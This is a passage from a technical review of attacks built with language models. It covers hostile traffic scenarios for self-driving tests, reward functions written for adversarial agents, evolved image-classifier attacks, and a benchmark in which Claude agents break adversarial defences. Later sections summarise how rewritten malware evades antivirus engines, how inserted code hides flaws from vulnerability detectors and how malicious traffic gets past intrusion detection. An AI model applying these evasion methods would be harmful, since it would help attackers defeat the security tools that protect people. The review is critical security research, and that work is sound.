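Even the 7 points may overstate the language model's advantage. Its function went through repeated rounds of feedback and the comparison used the best of three runs, whereas the rival rules were not tuned. Mei and colleagues mention no separate set of scenes for developing the function, so it may have been tuned on the test scenes. The feedback probably came from replayed drives too, because all three runs ended with success rates of at least 83 per cent, while no attack on the policy exceeded 55 per cent.

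An alternative is to compute the path score for every vehicle and attack with the one that scores highest. Mei and colleagues reject treating all vehicles as potential attackers as inefficient, but by their own figures a one-vehicle attack takes about 0.2 seconds per scene. If each scene held 20 vehicles, trying them all would take about four seconds per scene, or half an hour for the whole collection, much less than the 4.4 hours spent writing the function.

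### Retraining on the dangerous scenes

The same attack can also produce training material for the policy. Before training, LLM-attacker applies the finished function to every scene to choose the hostile vehicles, and these choices stay the same throughout. In each round of training, the program draws a scene, computes the hostile paths from the policy's latest drives in that scene, lets the policy drive against them, and updates the policy. The paths therefore change as the policy improves. This loop does not use the language model.

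Mei and colleagues trained policies on 385 scenes and tested them on the other 100. The table gives the percentage of test scenes with a crash, averaged over three training runs, and the share of the route that the policy completed in ordinary scenes.

| Training scenes | Crashes: ordinary scenes | One hostile vehicle | Two hostile vehicles | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 22.6 | 40.3 | 45.1 | 74.5 |
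| With two vehicles chosen by kinetic field | 19.5 | 31.1 | 37.4 | 61.9 |
| With one vehicle chosen by LLM-attacker | 13.3 | 22.8 | 29.9 | 78.6 |
| With two vehicles chosen by LLM-attacker | 8.8 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 75.4 |

Training the driving policy against two vehicles chosen by LLM-attacker cut its crashes by about half in the hostile scenes and by more than half in the ordinary ones. The policy still completed about as much of its route as before, so it did not avoid crashes by staying still.

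The first row also shows how often crashes happen without an attack. A policy trained on recorded scenes crashed in 22.6 per cent of ordinary test scenes. Adding one hostile vehicle raised this to 40.3 per cent, so more than half of the crashes under attack might have happened anyway. The 22.1 per cent rate for randomly chosen attackers in the earlier table is close to the rate without an attack, so those attackers may not have added any crashes.

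It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the language model's choices. LLM-attacker's function picked the hostile vehicles in the test scenes, which favours policies trained on its picks, but this can't explain the gain in ordinary scenes. The kinetic field was nearly as good at causing crashes, but training on its choices produced a much worse policy, whose route completion varied widely between the three runs. Mei and colleagues did not train a policy against random vehicles or the labelled vehicles that *CAT* uses, so the benefit could come largely from practising with any kind of danger.

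### KG-ASG: adding knowledge of collisions

LLM-attacker treats any collision as a success. When several hostile vehicles converge on the target, it can be unclear which one caused the crash, and an engineer learns little from the result. In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to produce crashes of a known type with a single cause.

Wang and colleagues first built a collection of collision types, drawing partly on the US road-safety agency's classification of pre-crash situations. Each entry gives a type of collision, the conditions in which it occurs, the area where the vehicles meet, the behaviour that triggers it, and guidance for staging it. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 1,500 examples based on this material, and called the result the Collision Expert.

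The Collision Expert considers each scene separately, unlike LLM-attacker's model. A risk formula shortens the list of vehicles, and the expert then selects a collision type, one primary vehicle to cause the crash, and up to two support vehicles. A support vehicle may block an escape route or press the target from behind, but it must not touch the target. The expert also suggests where and when the conflict should happen. Ordinary code picks each vehicle's path from 32 forecasts and rejects scenes that break its rules on roads, signals, vehicle dynamics and collisions.

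Against replayed drives, the attack caused a crash in 92.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 91.4 per cent for *CAT*. Against a learned policy, it succeeded in 39.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for *CAT*. Wang and colleagues took the figures for rival methods from other papers with similar set-ups and did not include LLM-attacker, so comparisons between versions of their own system are more informative.

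Without the Collision Expert, but with the same number of vehicles allowed, 93.0 per cent of scenes ended in a crash, slightly more than with the expert. Collisions with several vehicles occurred in 43.6 per cent of the scenes without the expert and in none of the scenes from the full system.

Wang and colleagues credit both the expert's knowledge and the rule against multiple collisions for bringing the figure to zero, but the rule alone would be enough, because the code rejects any scene that breaks it. Results from their intermediate versions also suggest that the rules were responsible. After the first stage of the expert's training, 84.2 per cent of scenes were valid attacks, in which only the primary vehicle hit the target and nobody broke a road or signal rule. A second stage, which also took the expert's roles into account when choosing paths, lowered this to 68.8 per cent because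 support vehicles kept joining the collision. Strict rules in the full system raised it to 92.2 per cent. The paper lacks a control with these rules but no expert, in which a formula picks the primary vehicle.

### Writing the adversary's reward

In the driving attacks so far, a forecasting model supplied the hostile behaviour. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning finds its own behaviour, and the attacker influences it through the reward function, code that computes a number from the situation before and after each action. A reward given only for victory is simple to write, but the adversary has to win by luck before it can learn how to win. A denser reward function speeds up learning by also rewarding progress, such as getting closer to the opponent, but a badly chosen reward can teach the adversary to collect it without ever winning.

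*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes ARCS, a method in which GPT-4o writes the adversary's reward function but never controls the adversary during a game. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and writes four candidate functions. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, briefly trains an adversary on each. GPT-4o then reads the training records, selects the best function and writes four new ones based on it. After four rounds, PPO trains the final adversary on the best function.

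One of the games is sumo between two humanoid robots, where a robot loses if it falls or leaves the ring. The reward that GPT-4o wrote for it pays mainly for increases in

φ = (1 − c) × standing + c × combat, with c = 0.3 + 0.7w

where w is the share of fights won so far. An adversary that has won nothing puts 70 per cent of the weight on staying upright. Once it wins 60 per cent of its fights, 72 per cent of the weight is on combat. Further terms reward victory and penalise wasted energy.

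A second component, which uses no language model, trains an auxiliary network to find critical states, the 20 to 40 moments when replacing the target's action with a random one would harm the target most. In sumo, the target failed in 65 per cent of fights when left alone, 68 per cent when it took random actions at random moments, and 88 per cent when it took them at critical ones. ARCS then trains the adversary further, giving it an extra reward at critical states when a small change in what the target observes produces a large change in what the target does. ARCS predicts the target's reactions with a surrogate trained on the target's observed behaviour.

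Jiang and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack in which the adversary cannot alter the target's actions, but the search for critical states repeatedly alters them. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the target that it can override in a simulator. The attacker also sees everything the target observes, and the prompt allows the reward function to query the target's policy for its action in any situation.

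The paper reports the attack's success rate in three robot games and three highway tasks, but not how much reward the target loses. The sparse reward is from Gleave and colleagues. The "fixed" reward comes from a 2021 method that raises the adversary's reward while lowering the target's.

| Task | Sparse | Fixed | Fixed + critical states | GPT-4o's reward | GPT-4o's reward + critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
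| Sumo | 37 | 51 | 59 | 60 | 65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51 | 74 | 79 | 80 | 85 |
| Kick and Defend | 68 | 80 | 86 | 87 | 91 |
| Highway merge | 33 | 38 | 44 | 53 | 60 |
| Highway exit | 28 | 41 | 45 | 51 | 55 |
| Highway cut-in | 27 | 33 | 38 | 51 | 54 |

GPT-4o's reward beat the fixed one by 6 to 9 points in the robot games and by 10 to 18 on the highway. In the robot games, adding critical states to the fixed reward brought it within a point of GPT-4o's reward, so a method without a language model achieved nearly the same gain. On the highway, GPT-4o's reward still led by 6 to 13 points after the same addition.

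The baselines may also be too weak. In the ARCS experiments, an adversary trained with the sparse reward won 51 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass, and one trained with the full ARCS attack won 85 per cent. Gleave and colleagues had reached 86 per cent with the sparse reward in 2019, using the best of five training runs.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to rewards tailored to each target's weaknesses, but the printed functions for the robot games contain little that is specific to a target. They reward good posture, useful positions and victory, which would help against any opponent. None of them queries the target's policy to see how it would react, although the prompt included that suggestion. All three include a small term for the adversary's reward minus the target's, much like the fixed reward they are supposed to improve on. One small term in the sumo function seems to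 be reversed, since it rewards the adversary when the opponent stands more upright than the adversary does.

Selection may explain part of the result, because GPT-4o had 16 attempts at a reward function and the older methods had one each. An imperfect function can still work if training eliminates worse ones. A fairer test would give a program 16 attempts at adjusting the weights of a dense reward written by a person. Another test could train an adversary against one target using the reward written for a different target, which would show whether tailoring the reward to the target matters.

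### Could the target have avoided the crash?

A runner that falls over because its opponent is lying down has plainly made a mistake, and we know it could have won because a runner that could not see the opponent did. Gleave and colleagues point out that driving, by contrast, depends on cooperation, so even the best possible driver may be exploitable by someone who refuses to cooperate. If a lorry swerves into a car that has no room to escape, we learn nothing about the car's policy from the crash. The same is true of some highway tasks in ARCS, where the adversary can succeed by blocking an exit.

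The usual measures of realism do not show whether the tested car could have avoided a crash, because a hostile vehicle can drive smoothly and still leave it no way out. Mei and colleagues compared the hostile vehicles' acceleration with that of real traffic and counted abnormal jerks, or abrupt changes in acceleration. LLM-attacker had the lowest rate of jerks, at 1.84 per cent, but the kinetic field was almost equal at 1.86 per cent and came closer to real acceleration. Wang and colleagues added physical limits to the traffic rules. Although the paper describes these limits as strict, its tests recorded violation rates of 13.0 per cent for acceleration and 19.4 per cent for sideways acceleration.

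Replacing the driver is more informative. KG-ASG caused crashes in 92.6 per cent of scenes when the target replayed a recording, but in only 47.4 per cent when a simple car-following rule drove, so a driver that only reacted to traffic could avoid about half of the crashes. The most successful of the three controllers tested crashed in 39.0 per cent of scenes. The attack then used each controller's evasive driving to adjust the timing and position of the hostile vehicles, and after up to five retries its success rate was between 52 and 55 per cent against all three. Wang and colleagues do not report in how many scenes every controller crashed. Those crashes would be the most likely to be unavoidable, and an engineer could set those scenes aside before blaming or retraining a policy.

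*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the target's fault in a crash part of the attack's goal. GPT-4o describes a type of accident, states when the target would be responsible for it, and writes six reward functions for the hostile cars. For a crash during a left lane change, the chosen function checks that the target was moving left, limits how sharply the hostile cars may steer and accelerate, and then determines whether the target was at fault. A person watches videos of the resulting crashes and selects the best function. A separate model then learns from examples to tell the intended accidents from others, and its scores guide further training.

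In a highway simulator with two hostile cars, a handwritten reward caused left-lane-change crashes that were the target's fault in 34 per cent of runs against one planning-based policy. GPT-4o's reward raised this to 97 per cent, and adding the extra model raised it to 100. These figures exaggerate the gap between the two rewards, because the handwritten one did not aim at any particular accident, and its three types of accident together occurred in about 76 per cent of runs. Against a learned policy with three hostile cars, GPT-4o's reward alone caused left-lane-change crashes in 32 per cent of runs. Adding the extra model raised this to 89 per cent, so most of that result came from a component that is not a language model.

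On a roundabout, the full method never caused any one type of accident in more than 25 per cent of runs, and it did worse than the handwritten reward in 4 of 18 comparisons. Against one policy, it caused rear-end crashes in 3 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent for the handwritten reward. Fault is also harder to judge on a roundabout, where drivers merge, give way and leave within a few seconds. Qiu and colleagues did not check GPT-4o's criteria against the judgments of independent accident experts.

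## Image classifiers: writing the attack algorithm

A language model's knowledge of words is of little direct use when the edit changes pixels, because pixel values have no names or descriptions from which the model could guess their importance. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The main attack below succeeds if it produces a wrong label while moving the picture a distance of less than 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the picture alters each number by about 0.009, or about two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

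A search can find the right changes by trial and error, but it may need thousands of queries per picture, and calling a language model for each one would be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore ask the language model to write the search procedure. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) notes that creating a reusable tool costs more at first but needs almost no further use of the language model. The functions for choosing hostile vehicles and rewarding adversarial robots had the same advantage. *DarkLLM* (2026) instead uses a language model to control a system that turns written instructions into pixel-level changes.

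### Walking along the boundary

In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the target's labels. Most small changes to a correctly classified picture leave its label the same, so they don't show the attacker which direction is promising. The attack therefore starts from a picture that already has a different label, such as a photograph of a lorry if the original shows a cat. It moves this picture towards the original until the two look alike, while keeping the target's label something other than "cat".

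In plain pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
x = a starting picture with a wrong label
repeat until the queries run out:
    new = generate(x, original, random noise, step size)
    if the target mislabels new, and new is closer to the original than x:
        x = new
    adjust the step size
return x
```

Suppose a picture consists of only two numbers, a and b. The target labels it "cat" when a + b is below 4 and "lorry" otherwise, but the attacker has no access to this rule. The original picture is (1, 1), and the attack starts from (1, 6).

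| Proposal | Target's label | Distance from original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | lorry | 5.00 | start |
| (1, 4) | lorry | 3.00 | keep |
| (1, 2) | cat | 1.00 | discard |
| (2, 3) | lorry | 2.24 | keep |
| (3, 3) | lorry | 2.83 | discard |
| (2.2, 2) | lorry | 1.56 | keep |

The attacker can calculate distances itself, so it doesn't need to query the target about (3, 3). The closest point with the wrong label is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41. A search that only moved straight from the start towards the original would have stopped at (1, 3), at a distance of 2. The sideways steps let the attack follow the boundary to a closer point.

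The Boundary Attack of 2018 works this way. HopSkipJump, from 2020, also uses only labels, but it makes many queries around the boundary to estimate a gradient, then moves in the estimated direction. People designed both methods by hand.

### L-AutoDA: evolving the proposal rule

In January 2024, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *L-AutoDA*, had a language model design part of a decision-based attack. They fixed the loop in the pseudocode and left only the "generate" function open. An evolutionary search then improved this function:

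1. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes the first set of functions. The prompt describes the inputs (the original, the best wrong-label picture so far, random noise and a step-size setting), lists operations such as addition and the dot product, and asks for a novel algorithm.
2. An ordinary program puts each function into the loop and attacks eight CIFAR-10 pictures, with at most 8,000 queries for each. The function's score is the average distance between the originals and the final pictures.
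3. The program keeps the best functions. The language model receives pairs of them and writes new ones that combine their ideas. It also makes small changes to some functions, to keep the set varied.
4. The program scores the new functions, and the cycle continues for 20 generations of ten.

A separate rule, taken from AutoDA, sets the step size. AutoDA is a 2022 system that searched for attack programs without a language model. The rule enlarges the step when more than a quarter of recent proposals have succeeded and shrinks it when fewer have.

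Testing twenty generations of ten functions on eight pictures each, with up to 8,000 queries per picture, takes as many as 12.8 million queries, enough to attack 1,280 pictures with 10,000 queries each. Few owners of a commercial classifier would fail to notice so many queries, so a real attacker would have to develop the function on a surrogate and then use it on the target. Guo and colleagues did not test this, since they used one network, a ResNet-18, throughout.

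### Results at equal numbers of queries

Guo and colleagues tested the best function from the last generation on 1,000 pictures. The table gives the average distance from the original, with the percentage of successful attacks in brackets.

| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.91 (14.7) | 1.09 (26.2) | 0.45 (65.5) |
| HopSkipJump | 2.05 (9.2) | 1.28 (16.1) | 0.90 (24.6) |
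| HopSkipJump, grid search | 2.65 (7.9) | 1.65 (13.9) | 1.13 (19.6) |
| L-AutoDA | 1.52 (0.0) | 0.62 (0.5) | 0.34 (80.3) |

L-AutoDA had the lowest average distance at every budget, but at 2,500 and 5,000 queries it had by far the lowest success rate. Its distances varied little from picture to picture. After 2,500 queries they averaged 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so no picture had come within 0.5. The Boundary Attack's distances varied about ten times as much, and some pictures were already close enough to count as successes. An attacker limited to 5,000 queries would do much better with the Boundary Attack. The evolutionary search scored functions only after 8,000 queries, so it did not select for ones that succeed quickly.

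L-AutoDA's advantage over the Boundary Attack also shrank outside development. Its average distance was 36 per cent lower in the scoring runs during development, but 23 per cent lower in the larger test at 10,000 queries.

The baselines raise further doubts. Guo and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as the state of the art, but in their tests it did worse than the older Boundary Attack at every budget, which suggests that its settings were a poor fit. They also left out AutoDA, which would have been the most useful comparison because it searches for the same kind of program without a language model. They estimate that L-AutoDA takes one to two days of work, compared with one to two months for an attack designed by hand or by a system like AutoDA.

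The results also describe only one evolved attack, and searches of this kind can be unreliable. FunSearch, a Google system that evolves programs with a language model, is known for a result on the cap set problem in combinatorics, but only 4 of its 140 runs found that result, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*.

### What the evolved function does

A function from the first generation mixed the two pictures and then randomly chose whether to add, subtract or multiply by noise. It did not scale the noise by the step size, so a typical proposal would have buried the picture in static. The final function is simpler:

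new = x + s(d + d/m) + s(n + s·n/m)

Here s is the step size, d is the difference between the original and the current picture x, n is random noise, and m is the larger of the lengths of d and n. Guo and colleagues credit the term d/m with making the search efficient, but it has almost no effect. Noise with 3,072 standard normal values has a length of about √3072, or 55, and two CIFAR-10 pictures are much closer together than that. So m is about 55, and d/m lengthens the step towards the original by less than 2 per cent. The last term matters even less, because s starts at 0.001. Without these two terms, the function becomes

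new ≈ x + s·d + s·n

which is a small step towards the original plus a small amount of noise. The Boundary Attack combines a step towards the original with a random sideways step in much the same way. Guo and colleagues say that the language model produced the algorithm from scratch, without human intervention, but people supplied the loop, the step-size rule and the list of ingredients. GPT-3.5 had probably also read descriptions of the Boundary Attack in training. The experiment shows that a language model can arrive at a competitive version of a known idea, which is useful to an attacker but falls short of inventing a new kind of attack.

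### Knowing about attacks and knowing about the subject

The function requires only a starting point with the wrong label, a way to measure distance and a target that returns labels. An attacker could therefore run it against a classifier of X-rays or sound recordings without knowing any medicine or acoustics. The fake-user attacks on recommenders, by contrast, depended on the language model's information about who might want a large display screen, which would be useless for promoting a novel.

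So a language model can contribute knowledge of how attacks work, which applies to many targets, as well as knowledge of one target's subject. The first kind has limits. L-AutoDA's function assumes that an input remains valid after small numerical changes, so it would not work on discrete data such as a knowledge graph. The formula suggests that the function would be useful against other image classifiers, but Guo and colleagues tested only one network.

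More recent attacks combine both kinds of knowledge. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used language models to tune and blend three existing image attacks. In July 2026 Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, extended the system to five attacks on deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as real or fake. The language model does not write a new algorithm here. It chooses among existing ones and adjusts their settings for each picture:

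1. Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, describes the face and points out odd textures, compression marks and other places worth changing. A program turns this report into a map of weights.
2. The five attacks run on three surrogate detectors. One changes many pixels slightly and another changes only a few. The rest bend the picture, alter its frequencies, or shuffle and rotate blocks of it while computing gradients. The weights direct the changes towards the places in the report.
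3. Qwen3, a text model, reviews progress on the surrogates. If an attack stalls, the model changes its settings, and it also selects how to blend the results.
4. The attacker sends the finished picture to the target once, only to record whether the attack worked.

The surrogates are convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches, while the two targets are transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other. Attacks often transfer poorly between these designs. Korgialas and colleagues report that ARMOR++ fooled the unseen targets significantly more often than ARMOR did, on both low- and high-quality pictures, and that it also beat AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that uses no language model. ARMOR++ has two more attacks and one more surrogate than ARMOR, so its lead over ARMOR doesn't show that the language model planned better.

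ARMOR++ has to run its language models again for every picture, but it does not query the target while preparing the attack. L-AutoDA's finished function runs without a language model but queries the target thousands of times per picture.

### AutoAdvExBench: breaking a defence from its code

L-AutoDA's language model filled in one function of a loop that people had written. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) sets a broader task. The language model receives the source code of a defence, an image classifier built to withstand adversarial changes, and has to write a program that defeats it. This is white-box access, the opposite of the access in a decision-based attack, so the benchmark measures skill at designing attacks rather than what an outsider could do to a hidden model.

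Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. Some of these defences train the classifier on attacked pictures, some try to detect and reject such pictures, and others try to clean them before classification. The benchmark also includes 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, whose makers rewrote published defences as short, clear code.

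For each defence, the language model must alter 1,000 pictures. On CIFAR-10 it may change each number by at most 8/255. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its normal value. When asked directly for an attack, none of the three language models tested produced one that worked, even in eight attempts. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent, a program that lets the language model run code and read the results, and divided the job into four steps. The numbers show how many of the 51 research defences passed each step with Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

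1. Get the defence to take a picture and return class scores (31).
2. Rewrite it so that a program can compute gradients (22).
3. Run the single-step fast gradient sign method (13).
4. Repeat the step many times to make a stronger attack (11).

Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent attempted an attack. The agent never got 20 defences into a usable form, often because it could not convert the code that altered the pictures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that it does not contain. Some later failures involved a poor grasp of attacks. In one, the agent replaced a missing gradient with its own, which returned the sum of the pixels and gave no useful direction.

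The table shows the percentage of defences that each system broke. The last two rows come from the July 2025 conference version, in which Carlini and colleagues also combined several agents.

| System | Exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Testing only on the exercises would have hidden most of this difference. Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so these 2025 scores do not indicate what a language model could do now.

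Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to the difficulty of real code. The step-by-step results support this, but some of the research defences may also be harder to break. Several are classifiers trained on attacked pictures, and a defence that keeps more than half of its accuracy under every known attack cannot count as broken. One of these classifiers, TRADES, scored 85.4 per cent on unaltered pictures and 57.2 per cent under the strongest attack in the March tests. A fairer comparison would use the original and rewritten forms of the same defences.

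Exposure to published attacks seems to have helped the agent little. Researchers had already broken some of the defences, and the language model's training data may have included descriptions of how. But when Carlini and colleagues gave the agent the paper describing the earlier attack, its success rate did not improve significantly. The agent often failed before it could apply the paper's advice.

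The benchmark also lacks a comparison with gradient-free search. A decision-based attack needs only the first of the four steps, getting the defence to accept images and return labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed that step for 31 research defences but broke only 11, so it could have run a label-only search on the other 20 without repairing any gradients. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free search can break many defences, and their rules don't limit queries or computing time. Running the Boundary Attack on all 31 would show how many defences the agent could have broken without designing an attack.

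## Malware, code and network-traffic detectors: changes that must preserve function

A malicious program that has been altered to evade detection must still run and do its work. This is a stricter condition than in an attack on an image classifier, where the altered picture only has to look much the same. If the program crashes on launch, the attack has failed, even if every antivirus product passes the file as harmless. Similarly, altered malicious network traffic must still have its intended effect on the receiving system, and a security flaw hidden in source code must still be there after the edit.

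Checking that an edit preserved function is also hard. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers use partial tests. The reported success of an attack therefore depends on how strict these tests are.

### Feature tables and real objects

Many detectors first measure an object, such as a web page, and then classify the measurements. Let z be the object, φ the measuring step and f the classifier, so that the detector's output is f(φ(z)). A feature-space attack edits the measurements φ(z) to find values v that f classifies as harmless. A real-object attack edits z itself and must produce an object z′ that the detector classifies as harmless and that still does what z did.

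A successful row v is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can build a working object with those measurements. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing page that imitates Google. An attack on the features might produce a row in which 100 per cent of the page's links are empty and 20 per cent lead to other sites, a combination no real page could have. It might also give the value 0.5 to a feature that can only be 0 or 1.

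Ben-Tov and colleagues built a white-box attack that uses no language model. It learns such rules from data and adjusts the row to obey them. In a test on phishing pages, they turned these rows into real pages more successfully than rows from earlier methods. The learned rules may be incomplete, and obeying them does not show that the finished page would deceive anyone. Such rules also offer little protection against attacks. Earlier work had reported success rates of at most 60 per cent for attacks that had to obey a certain kind of rule, but Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6 per cent with the same kind.

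A language model can edit source code directly, so it never produces a set of feature values that no program could have, but its edits can still break the program.

### LLMalMorph: rewriting existing malware

*LLMalMorph* (July 2025) measures how well an ordinary language model can produce new versions of existing malware. The researchers used ten Windows programs whose source code was already public, including ransomware and programs that steal information. The programs ranged from 230 to 8,031 lines. Codestral-22B, an open coding model running on a single graphics card, rewrote them one function at a time under six general strategies, and a person fixed whatever stopped the result from compiling. The attacker needs the malware's source code but receives no feedback from the detectors.

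The study's 618 variants are far from independent. Each variant generally kept the previous variant's rewritten functions and added one more, so ten programs and six strategies gave about 60 series of roughly ten variants each. One effective edit early in a series could lower detection for every later variant in that series.

The researchers submitted the variants to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many commercial antivirus engines. Fewer engines flagged the variant than the original in 449 cases (73 per cent). The researchers call these variants "evasive", although many engines still detected them. The table gives the average share of engines that flagged each of the seven programs with published averages. The last column shows how many of the evasive variants passed the test of function.

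| Program | Original flagged | Variants flagged | Evasive variants that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector (virus) | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75.0% |
| RansomWar (ransomware) | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| HiddenVNC (remote control) | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Dexter (payment-terminal trojan) | 83.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Fungus (general crimeware) | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |
| Conti (ransomware) | 65.3% | 63.7% | 19.6% |
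| Babuk (ransomware) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 30.0% |

Exeinfector, the smallest program, had by far the largest drop. The percentages are consistent with about 72 engines, so each engine accounts for about 1.4 percentage points. The average drops for Conti and Babuk are therefore roughly one engine each. Even the lowest VirusTotal figures in the paper are between 28 and 30 per cent, so about 20 engines still flagged the file.

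A second service, Hybrid Analysis, gave broadly similar results, but its scores are less reliable because it sometimes skipped the antivirus scan and used other methods that inflated them. Some rewriting also increased detection there, with one kind raising Exeinfector's detection rate from 27 to 41 per cent. Vendors constantly update their engines, so all these figures apply only to the products of 2025.

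### How many variants still worked

To test function, the researchers ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. They compared the sequences of API calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. The score is

score = (length of the longest sequence of calls found in the same order in both programs) / (number of calls in the original)

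and a variant passed if it scored at least 0.96. Suppose the original makes 100 calls. A variant that makes 97 of them in the same order passes, whatever other calls it adds, even if the three missing calls did the essential work. A variant that gets the same result through different calls fails. The test can therefore err in both directions, and a recorded run only covers the parts of the program that happened to execute.

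The researchers set the threshold after comparing some variants with the originals in a second sandbox, but their explanation is confusing. They write that most variants with their key behaviour intact scored at or below 0.96, which suggests the test may reject many working programs.

The pass rate among the evasive variants ranged from 20 per cent for Conti to 86 per cent for RedPetya, another ransomware program. The paper's summary highlights the four programs with rates above 66 per cent, but the simple average over all ten is about 52 per cent. If that average applied to all 449 evasive variants, about 230 of the 618 would have both lowered detection and passed the test, though this estimate is rough because the programs had different numbers of variants. Codestral-22B dates from 2024, and much better coding models have appeared since, so the share of programs it broke does not show how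 many a current model would break.

The manual repairs took 13.67 hours, or 1.3 minutes per variant. Averaged over only the 230 or so useful variants, that is still less than four minutes each. But an expert in this kind of malware research made the repairs and aimed only to get the code to compile. Restoring the function of the variants that failed the test would have taken longer.

### The machine-learning classifiers

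The paper reports an attack success rate of up to 91 per cent against a machine-learning classifier. The researchers tested three classifiers, each set to raise false alarms on 0.1 per cent of harmless files. Two flagged none of the ten original programs, so there was no detection to evade. The third, Malgraph, flagged four.

The researchers tested four programs with six strategies against Malgraph, which gave 24 success rates. Fifteen of these are zero, and the average is about 20 per cent. The highest, 91 per cent, probably represents 10 of 11 variants in one series of Babuk. The researchers did not report how many of the variants that evaded Malgraph still worked. Only 30 per cent of the Babuk variants with lower detection on VirusTotal passed the function test.

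The researchers also ran Malguise, an older attack that searches for changes to the finished program file and uses no language model. It fooled Malgraph on three of the four programs. On VirusTotal, its files had higher detection rates than the average *LLMalMorph* variant for three programs and a slightly lower rate for the fourth. The differences were at most 6 points, and Malguise produced only one file per program, each optimised against Malgraph. The researchers did not compare *LLMalMorph* with a simple program that makes random source-code edits that preserve function, so it is unclear how much of the drop in detection required a language model.

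### EaTVul: hiding a flaw from a code detector

Some companies use neural networks to look for security flaws in source code. An attacker who wants a project to accept flawed code may try to make such a detector classify it as safe. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *EaTVul* by inserting short passages of code that are supposed to have no effect. They trained a surrogate model on public code to find which features it associated with safe code, then had ChatGPT write passages containing those features. A genetic search tested combinations of these passages on the target detector and kept the most successful.

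The attacker could query the target but had no access to its parameters. Liu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker's training data overlapped with the target's, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

The table gives the average success rate over five collections of C and C++ code. AST-EVD and Asteria classify code from its syntax tree, while LineVul uses a transformer.

| Target | One passage | Two | Three | Four |
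|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-EVD | 51% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
| Asteria | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| LineVul | 39% | 72% | 90% | 99% |

The success rate given in the abstract is above 83 per cent for more than two passages, but one of the results for three passages is 78 per cent. The limit on inserted code also matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues set it at fewer than eight lines, but if it applied to each passage separately, four passages could add as many as 28 lines.

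Some of the perfect scores are also based on very few cases. One collection, from the telephone software Asterisk, has only 102 flawed functions. Liu and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of the data for testing, so the test set would contain about 15 flawed functions if it had the same proportion of them as the whole collection.

The search accounts for much of the attack's success. In a test on 20 functions from each of four collections, passages chosen at random succeeded 45 per cent of the time on average, while those chosen by the search succeeded 80 per cent. Two older tools that rewrite code without a language model succeeded in 20 to 66 per cent of cases on three kinds of flaw, compared with 84 to 99.5 per cent for EaTVul. But this comparison does not separate the effect of ChatGPT's writing from that of the search. A useful control would have run the same search on passages copied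 from ordinary safe code.

### A passage that is supposed to do nothing

Liu and colleagues checked function with an analysis tool that removed passages that would not compile or that shared data with the surrounding program. The argument is that code with no connection to the rest of a program cannot change what the program does. They do not report testing the altered programs by running them.

One of the paper's own examples, a passage with a loop that prints ten lines of text, shows why this is insufficient. The loop shares no data with the surrounding code and could pass both checks, but if the program ever reached it, the extra text would appear in the output. That might be harmless, or it might cause errors if another program reads the output. Running each program's existing tests before and after the edit would have caught many such cases, and a second test could have confirmed that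 the original flaw was still there.

### Network traffic

Traffic detectors often use summaries of a connection, such as the number of packets, their average size and the total number of bytes. These figures must agree with each other, so an attacker who changes only one of them may describe traffic that cannot exist. Even if the traffic can exist, the attack may fail because the receiving computer rejects the traffic or because the changes remove its malicious effect.

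The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025) lists about ten studies from 2022 to 2025 under the use of language models to generate traffic that evades detection. However, one of the highest success rates comes from NetMasquerade, a system presented in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025). It uses a model of the BERT type, an early language-model design, trained on ordinary network traffic instead of text, so it is not a general-purpose language model. NetMasquerade uses this model with reinforcement learning to adjust malicious traffic, and it penalises changes that make the attack less effective. The target returns only a label. NetMasquerade succeeded in more than 96 per cent of attempts on average, across six detection systems and 80 scenarios, with no more than ten modification steps.

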